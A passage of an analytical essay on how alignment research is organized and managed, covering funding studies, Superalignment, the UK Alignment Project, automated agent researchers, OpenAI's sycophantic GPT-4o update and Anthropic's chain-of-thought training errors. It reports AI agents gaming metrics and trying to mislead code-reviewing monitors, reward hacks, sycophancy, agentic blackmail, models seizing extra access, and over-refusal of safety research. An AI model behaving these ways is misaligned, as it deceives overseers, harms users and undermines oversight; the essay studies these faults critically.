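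Hierarchical teams, which had a smaller share of leaders, produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers gained more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term. The pattern held for the same person working in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size.

Comparing the same scientist's work on different teams controls for differences between people, but not between projects. A scientist may join a hierarchical team to run a large clinical trial and a flat one to explore a hunch. The trial would probably produce less novel work even without a leader. Team members' roles on most of the 16 million papers are also estimates. The result is consistent with hierarchy narrowing the range of ideas a team explores, but it does not show that a laboratory would become more inventive if it removed its managers.

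### Funding people or projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is more relevant to the dispute between the virus program and its critics. It compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chooses people instead of projects and supports them for five years at a time. It lets them change direction, and if it does not renew their funding, it reduces it gradually. The National Institutes of Health mostly pays for defined projects, and a scientist whose project fails may have trouble renewing the grant.

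The economists followed 73 scientists whom the foundation had appointed in the mid-1990s. They compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose records resembled the appointees'. They estimated that the foundation's support raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent, and the number of papers among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The appointees also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests that they were taking more risks.

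The foundation did not choose its scientists at random. Its reviewers may have seen signs, not visible in publication records, that some people were about to do their best work. The appointees also received prestige and generous funding, so freedom and long terms may not account for the whole effect.

The comparison helps explain why the Zinder report blamed almost automatic renewal for poor research, while Azoulay and his colleagues found good results from patient funding. The virus program's contractors had secure funding, but they had to work on the program's question and report on it two or three times a year. The foundation's scientists could abandon an unproductive question, and they had first been selected through a demanding competition. Secure funding may do more good when scientists are free to change what they work on.

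All three studies measure success by citations, and a manager with a deadline can reasonably object that this is the wrong measure. Wu and his colleagues give an example themselves. In 1995 physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted seventy years earlier, and their leader later shared a Nobel Prize for it. The physicists' paper has a strongly negative disruption score because people who cite it usually cite the earlier work too. They had solved a problem that others had set, which counts as development under this score.

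The studies also don't record whether a team was trying to solve a particular problem, or whether it solved that problem in time to be useful. Engineers explained the swings in Apollo 10's fuel cell before the next launch, which was what the program needed, but their work would not have raised any of these scores.

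## How alignment research is organized in 2026

The National Cancer Institute could chart the whole search for a leukemia virus, but nobody in alignment research could now draw such a chart of their field. People often complain that the field is scattered and mostly corporate. It is scattered, with many groups choosing their own problems, but whether it is mostly corporate depends on whether one counts people, money or access to the most capable models.

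### People

A public count from September 2025 put the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff in technical AI safety, at 68 organizations. Technical safety is broader than alignment, since it also includes security and tests of what models can do. The compiler found the organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff. Sorting the entries by type of employer gives roughly this:

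| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 15% |
| Government institutes | 50 | 8% |
| University groups | 125 | 20% |
| Nonprofits, startups and independent researchers | 355 | 57% |

The list has obvious flaws. It includes one nonprofit twice and gives a Berkeley center 10 people, though a researcher there said the number was closer to 18. The researcher also complained that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

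The figures for the labs are the least reliable. The list gives OpenAI only 15 people, while other reports put its safety staff at around 200. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted 373 people working on safety at four labs, about 3.4 percent of their staff. Much of the gap between the two counts is probably due to different definitions, since a safety role can mean alignment research, policy work or handling abuse of a product. Team sizes also vary widely, and reports put xAI's safety team at two or three people.

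Using Olson's figures for the labs instead of the list's raises the labs' share to about 40 percent. So companies probably employ less than half of the people in the field, even by the higher count of lab staff.

The largest government employer is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its grants page, *The Alignment Project*, reports that the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. Many of them test models rather than do alignment research.

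### Money

Outside the labs, a few philanthropists supply much of the money, and the amounts are rising fast. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, the biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and is more than doubling its AI safety giving in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million, more than three times its 2025 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by the programmer Jaan Tallinn, has typically given $30–40 million a year.

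Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. The bulletin's estimate for 2026 is about $354 million. The running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the estimate doubles that increase to cover the full year. It could be far too high if a few large gifts came early in the year.

Adding these sums together would be a mistake because some funders give to one another, so the same dollar can appear twice. The totals also include policy work, training courses and, in Macroscopic's case, research on the welfare of AI systems, but leave out what the labs spend on their own alignment teams. The evidence is therefore much better for showing growth than for estimating the size of the alignment budget.

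### What outsiders cannot reach

The labs' clearest advantage is their access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a grant for outside researchers, acknowledges that independent groups often struggle to do work that requires both. It also argues that the labs have no advantage in many kinds of research, and that outsiders should explore theories that do not fit any company's plans.

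Researchers outside the labs can experiment on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and some get help with the cost. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's training service. UK AISI advertises priority access to top models, which few universities could match. But an outside group normally cannot train an unfinished version of a lab's next model or test a new method in the system the lab uses to train its products.

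Outsiders also learn about internal results only when a lab publishes them or somebody discloses them. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticizing the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he had not known of the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

The executives who allocate a lab's computing power strongly influence which research happens there. OpenAI describes its alignment work as closely tied to building and releasing models. This gives researchers real systems to study, but it may also favor problems that matter for the next release over those that will matter only for much more capable systems. OpenAI once set up a team to work on these longer-term problems.

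### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* is the closest alignment research has come to announcing a crash program. On 5 July 2023, the company said it would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. It promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead the new team.

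The team did not plan to solve the whole problem itself. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to run many copies. The plan for making the first such system trustworthy had three parts:

1. Find a training method that still works on tasks too hard for people to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how a model's behavior on supervised tasks carries over to unsupervised ones.
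2. Check the result by searching automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Test the checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the team's methods catch them.

This was a reasonable research plan, but its criterion for success was much less clear than Apollo's, where it would be obvious whether an astronaut had come home. A footnote defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem had been solved. Experts could disagree for years about whether the team had met that standard.

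In its best-known paper, published in December 2023, the team used a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. Five months later Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team, ten months into its four-year program, and moving them to other jobs in the company.

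Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). It got a share of the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and the company usually refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

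All of these sources spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances. But their accounts match what Leike said publicly, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. They disagreed mainly about timing. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and the staff forced the board to take him back. Another said the team had been short from the beginning. Sutskever did no further work at OpenAI after that, and according to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments over resources.

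The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. It referred to computing power secured by July 2023, and AI companies keep buying more, so the company could keep its promise and still give the work a tiny share. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles that every year. Twenty units spread evenly over four years would be 5 percent of the total in the first year, but less than 1 percent in the fourth (5 ÷ 800).

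Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a reply and said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about how to make future models safe. This strategy differed from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier, though it is defensible, since theories about systems that don't exist yet are hard to check.

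Superalignment had a deadline, a famous leader and a public commitment of resources, but it lacked the authority to collect those resources. Bernard Schriever needed approval for only one plan a year on Atlas, while Leike's team had to compete for computing power every quarter with groups whose work led to products. When Sutskever fell out with Altman, he lost the kind of backing James Webb had from President Kennedy. This history fits the view that a crash program needs a protected budget and a patron. It cannot show that the team would have solved alignment with the full 20 percent it was promised, and the team's ten months were too short to judge its research.

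Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Leike went to Anthropic, where he helped revisit the problem from the December 2023 paper with AI agents doing the research.

### Sixty grants, then one laboratory

The Alignment Project took almost the opposite approach from Superalignment. UK AISI started it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities to fund many separate projects chosen by competition. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

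Sixty projects won grants, about one in thirteen of those that applied. By then new partners had increased the fund to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, with individual grants between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not affect which projects won. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed.

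The winners had little in common apart from the subject. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

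This variety is the main argument for such a program, because the leading labs build similar systems in similar ways and one mistaken assumption could make them all fail. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for its grant, saying that outside work would be especially valuable if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale. The weakness of a grant program is that the people running it can't move most of the researchers onto the most promising idea in two weeks, as Robert Oppenheimer did in 1944.

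UK AISI and the government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, said that a second round of the program would open in the summer of 2026. The project's website now says that applications are closed and that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Members of the team that ran the project have left to try a more concentrated effort. In June 2026 they joined researchers from Timaeus, a small nonprofit, to found Resolution, originally called Sequent. Its cofounder Geoffrey Irving had been UK AISI's chief scientist. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

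According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, its founders think that good theoretical work is under way in universities and small nonprofits but moves at academic speed, while the labs have faster feedback and far more resources. They want a critical mass of researchers in close contact, a lot of computing power, and salaries well above academic ones, though lower than the pay and shares a lab can offer. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain, and the rest depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive called the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety.

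The Alignment Project's £27 million, shared among 60 projects, is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. One new organization has secured about three times that amount and may get more than four times as much.

The people who ran the dispersed program now prefer to put many researchers in one organization. This is only weak evidence about what they learned, because they had an obvious interest in the new plan and the 60 projects have had little time to produce results. They also still pursue a variety of approaches. Reed (2026), who interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes Resolution's program as a portfolio of neglected bets. Irving expects an important change as models surpass human intelligence, and he thinks nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work then.

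### Agents as researchers

Both approaches assume that skilled people are scarce. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic tested how much of the work AI agents could do instead. Their experiments also provide some direct evidence about management, because a researcher can run the same team of agents twice with different instructions, which nobody could do with the Manhattan Project.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem from Superalignment's 2023 paper. A weak model labels some data, for instance by judging which of two chatbot answers is better, and often gets it wrong. The task is to train a stronger model from these faulty labels so that it performs as well as if the labels had been right. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

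(trained model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60 percent and the strong model would score 80 percent with correct labels, a method that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their results and code, and recovered 97%. The agents' work took about 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, an average Alignment Project grant would buy around 27,000 agent-hours.

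The score probably overstates what the agents discovered. The researchers concede that the test data in effect became part of the search, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose, to learn the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

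The best method carried over to mathematics and programming problems. Another successful method, tried on a much larger Claude model in Anthropic's own training system, improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly. Outsiders could have repeated most of the experiment, because it used small public models and the code is available, but only people inside Anthropic could find out that the method did not yet help in the company's training system.

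### How much direction helped

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately loose research direction and let the agents in the other team choose their own. The directed team improved faster and ended with a better score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model train on its own answers.

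Agents did worse with more detailed instructions. Those that had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and analysis did less well than those with no prescribed steps, because the sequence led them to run full experiments before doing a quick check of an idea. Agents also did worse when given a pool of specific ideas written in advance. Both findings come from trial runs during development, so they are less certain than the comparison of the two teams, which itself covered only one team of each kind.

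Groves and Oppenheimer managed people in a similar way, making sure from the center that different groups tried different things but leaving the groups to work out how. The result also casts doubt on the idea that a scattered field will explore widely by itself, because the undirected agents mostly chose the same things even though they were free to choose anything. Copies of one model are more alike than human researchers are, but human researchers also read the same papers and apply to the same funders.

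A larger study did not find the same benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small public models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and received scores on several tests, but not on a further test that was hidden from them. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden test.

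The researchers then collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The 30 runs that started from these ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, and the variety of methods the agents tried had no clear relation to their progress.

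The two studies may not contradict each other. Wen and colleagues assigned loose directions, while Chen and colleagues supplied a specific idea and told the agent to implement it first. The agents in the later study also began with a shared survey of earlier research, so they may already have known where to look. The faults they worked on also had published remedies. On flattery, 98 percent of the methods followed the approach of a single earlier paper, and that was enough to make progress. On a problem without a known remedy, agents that all followed one approach could all get stuck at the same point.

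Communication seemed to matter more than direction. The team closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score on flattery when agents could read one another's results in a forum, and 17 percent when the researchers removed the forum. Removing the survey of earlier work lowered performance by nearly nine points. These comparisons rest on single runs, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but they suggest that sharing results helps, as the weekly colloquium at Los Alamos did.

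The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods.

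Managers would then face a different bottleneck. Wen and colleagues think the hard part of alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing metrics that agents can optimize without exploiting them. In the later study, monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to get a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. Using more agents may also bring risks, since a study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned.

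In 2026, dozens of agents working under one person or a small staff wrote very large mathematical proofs that a computer could check line by line. The people in charge could state the goal exactly, and a proof that passed the check was correct however the agents had found it. This made cheating nearly impossible and removed most of the need to supervise the steps. Resolution wants to bring alignment research closer to that situation, and Sequent argued in its launch announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But somebody still has to show that the theorem describes the real system and that its assumptions hold. No equivalent check exists yet for open-ended questions, such as whether a model smarter than its overseers is hiding its intentions.

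So agents have greatly reduced the effort needed for the work closest to a known design. They have also partly achieved Superalignment's first aim, an automated researcher, before the 2027 deadline. This came mostly from general progress in AI, without a crash program devoted to that aim. The harder part of the plan was to establish that such a researcher can be trusted on work that people cannot check, and neither study tested this.

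### The four features

The table uses the definitions used for the earlier programs but splits concentrated talent into its two parts. The entries for the labs are judgments based on limited public evidence.

| Feature | Inside a frontier lab | Across the field |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Yes, but executives hold it, not alignment leaders | No |
| Systems engineering | Partly | No |
| Configuration control | Partly | No |
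| Ablest people recruited | Many | Spread over labs, nonprofits, universities and government |
| People in one place | Largely | In a few clusters |

A lab's executives can settle disputes and withhold resources, so they meet the strict test of central authority. But they run a whole company, and alignment competes with other work for its computing power. Coefficient Giving has some influence across the field through its grants, but it cannot stop projects that others fund, and the labs do not need its money.

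Systems engineering matters inside a lab because fixes can interfere with one another, much as a change to a missile's nose cone affected its engines. Chen and colleagues had one Claude model train an early version of another, Claude Opus 4.8, to correct ten faults. The training model had to address all ten together, and any method that made one of them significantly worse was rejected. In about 60 hours, it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The test covered only those ten faults, so the resulting model and the released version may differ considerably in other ways.

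The same study used a strict form of configuration control. An automated monitor had to approve each method's code before the agent could run it, and approve it again after any edit. A second monitor checked that the code matched a written description, which the agent could not alter once results came in. The Air Force imposed similar controls on missile contractors after 1959. Labs also review new models before release, but an experiment's rules are little evidence of how strictly a company controls changes to its products.

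The field as a whole has no common design, so a change board would have little to control. Different groups' results have to fit together only when a lab builds them into a model. An outside group that finds a better method has to persuade a lab to try it, and no one can require the lab to.

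## Change control at an AI company: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

AI companies keep modifying models that people already use, so a change board would have plenty to do inside a lab. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update the following Monday because the model flattered users too much, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy also includes confirming users' doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging rash decisions, as well as praising bad ideas. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and the second is detailed enough to compare the company's process with the configuration control that the Air Force and NASA used.

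### What went into the update

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company makes these updates. Engineers train a base model on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Separate signals might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

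The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 20 percent of the total, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6, so training favors honesty. If a second change shifts another 20 percentage points of weight from the main signal to the ratings, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Engineers who tested either change alone would have seen the honest answer score higher.

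OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller explanation is more plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

### The tests and the testers

The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that one candidate, which employees called HH, stood out in this test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

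That result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to the model's training. A model trained to please users should do well on a test of whether it pleases them, even if its advice is poor.

The warning came from people who had talked to the model. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The difference matters because a manager can do more with a complaint about flattery than with a feeling that something is off. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because of the good results from users.

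By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman publicly admitted that the last couple of updates were. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. It did not introduce a less flattering default model until August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases, and the reporting does not establish what part any version played.

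### How a change board would have handled it

Configuration control starts from an agreed baseline. OpenAI had an advantage here over the Air Force, whose missiles often differed from their drawings. A trained model is a file, so a company can keep an exact copy and restore it within a day. But an exact copy keeps the original's faults, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have shown the fault in the old version, GG.

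The next steps are a written request and a review by everyone the change affects. OpenAI's expert testers examined the model only after engineers had combined the changes into a finished candidate. A board would have asked the Model Behavior team much earlier what training on users' ratings might do. The team could have answered well, because a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own published guidelines discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. So the company knew about the hazard and could have measured it, and a board that insisted on a measurement would probably have stopped HH.

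Some reviewers at OpenAI could stop a release, but their tests mostly covered harm a malicious user might do with the model and dangerous capabilities such as helping to build bioweapons. The company used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block releases, and the testers' impressions had no formal weight.

George Low, who ran the change board on Apollo, presumed against every change, so anyone who wanted one had to justify it. OpenAI's testers instead had to argue against a model that users liked. A board like Low's would not have given the testers a veto either.

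OpenAI has since promised to treat deception, false statements, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or based on testers' judgment, and even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy. These changes are an improvement, though OpenAI did not name anyone who would decide when a doubt is serious enough to block a release. The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned all employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A rule about blocking releases will do little if the person applying it also has to meet that target.

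The last step is keeping a record. Because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, it did not announce the release in advance, and its release notes said too little about what had changed. It now promises to explain even small updates, including their known limitations. In a blog post that shares its title with OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Willison (2025) compared that account to a good report on a service outage. But such a report is written after the damage, while a change board writes down the expected effects beforehand so that it can later check whether it was right.

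### A model has no parts list

The comparison with a rocket fails for the model itself. Training adjusts the same parameters for everything the model does, so engineers cannot remove the effect of users' ratings from a finished model the way a launch crew can remove a faulty valve. OpenAI therefore had to choose between whole versions, and it accepted some flattery to keep the improvement in math.

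Reviewers also have no engineering drawing that shows what a change will do, so they have to train a model to find out. Ten proposed changes can be combined in 1,023 ways (2¹⁰ − 1), and no company will train that many models to learn which changes interact.

A less serious episode shows that a training reward can affect responses it was never applied to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found that its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. One of ChatGPT's optional personalities was "Nerdy", and the reward signal for it happened to favor metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, which made such mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy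 instructions, which the reward did not cover.

Nobody could have traced the goblin habit the way one man could trace the wires between the Saturn rocket and its spacecraft. The habit also passed from one model to the next because OpenAI trained on some of its models' own writing. The company first measured the problem in November, after releasing GPT-5.1, but found the cause only after it had released GPT-5.4 and begun training GPT-5.5. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

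Schriever's missile program had the same trouble when it built the next missile before anyone understood why the last one had failed. A change board might reasonably have allowed the goblins, since they did no harm. But a more dangerous habit that was harder to spot could spread in the same way.

### Errors in the training pipeline

The pipeline that produces a model consists of data, practice tasks and the code that scores the model's attempts at those tasks. People, or AI agents working for them, write these parts, and somebody can inspect each one before it is used.

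Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses a mistake that such an inspection should have caught. Current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic generally avoids rewarding or penalizing this text, because a model could learn to write reasoning that looks good and reveals less about what it is doing. In about 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the reasoning. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and math tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

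It was not the first such mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from an AI safety group, describes a separate, much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. Still earlier, Opus 4's reasoning could be scored during training, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. The essay speculates that many groups were building practice tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Responsibility for the joints between Europa's stages was lacking in much the same way.

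Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the scoring code received. If 8 percent of all samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9 percent. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have found it less than 1 percent of the time. To look for errors that rare, a program could change only the reasoning in many samples and see whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Outsiders may underestimate the work, but an error that reaches three models in a row is strong evidence that nobody was doing even the simple check.

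Anthropic inspects its practice tasks before training. It found and fixed numerous faults this way, but knows that it missed some. It also uses automated monitoring during training. In a test on known reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, a key part of this monitoring reliably caught about 90 percent. One hack it missed was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic does not think its errors made this model dangerous, but concedes that the same standard of rigor "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

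### Reviews before use

Labs have also started to review models before their own staff rely on them. When Anthropic first used Mythos Preview internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. The company's tests had missed the most worrying behavior from that early period, which emerged in employees' daily use. Anthropic then added practice tasks that penalize a model for giving itself extra access or destroying things to get around an obstacle. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights a new 24-hour alignment review that a model must undergo before agents based on it are used more widely inside the company. This review is the closest thing either lab has described to a change board's approval step, although a day is not long to look for behavior that earlier tests missed.

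For public releases, the main record is the system card, a long document about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers the tests required by the company's safety framework and outside testing by the evaluator METR. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and released the model. That may have been the right decision, but the card describes only what the company tested, not what it would have refused to release. A count of rejected changes, like the one Low kept, would be better evidence of how strict the review is.

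The cards now use some of the practices of configuration control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Fable 5, opens with a dated list of corrections, such as figures labeled with the wrong model's name. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz's commentary on the November card, describes the card's section on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning a report of what has changed since an earlier assessment. NASA similarly defined a spacecraft as a baseline plus the approved changes. Assessing a model this way saves work, but the result is reliable only if the earlier assessment was sound and the new model resembles the old one. Anthropic relied less than usual on that resemblance for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases.

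### Known faults and missing science

Change control is arguably the most useful practice AI companies could take from Apollo. A company can adopt it without a president's backing or one leader for the whole field, and without waiting for its competitors. NASA made it work on a design that was still changing quickly. Redwood Research adds that labs plan to rely on safety tests to decide when to slow down or stop. If an unnoticed training error has spoiled those tests, the results will mislead the lab however good its theories are. The danger grows as AI agents take over more of the development, since they may overlook such errors or introduce them on purpose.

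This argument is convincing for the pipeline. But the rule that scoring code must not see a model's reasoning exists only because researchers had worked out why it matters. A board can enforce such a rule but has no way of discovering the next one. Even after finding the error, Anthropic could not say whether it had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, whereas a NASA engineer who found the wrong part in a fuel cell could have put it on a test stand.

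Some faults would also get past a board that judged each item correctly. Anthropic warns that training examples may each be harmless and still teach a model something bad in combination. In one case, its models had begun refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research because an imbalance between sets of safety training data had taught them to refuse requests written in a certain style. Anthropic showed that the style was causing the refusals and then corrected the balance. A reviewer looking at one example at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

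That was a research result, which can take much longer than the few weeks Apollo's engineers had between flights. Anthropic needed several months to develop a remedy for its models' tendency to blackmail when working as agents. It has deliberately left some other problems alone, including models reporting their users' suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, because it has not yet done enough analysis to justify a fix.

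## Proposals for a single alignment project, and the objections

Anthropic can decide which of its own models' faults to study first, but nobody can set such priorities for the whole field. Several people have proposed projects that would give someone this power, or have worked out what such a project would need. Some would centralize only safety rules and research, while others would also put the building of the most capable models under one authority.

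### What each proposal would centralize

*Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022) describes a scenario in which scientists and officials realize that some company will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within months or a few years. They also realize that the result will probably be catastrophic unless somebody makes it safe, so they start a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. Van Merwijk wanted to know what researchers would have to do beforehand for such a project to succeed. He did not argue that the scenario was likely or desirable.

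*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) proposes that the government compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee them. Companies could continue low-risk work as before, but would need outside audits for models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centers cut off from outside networks.

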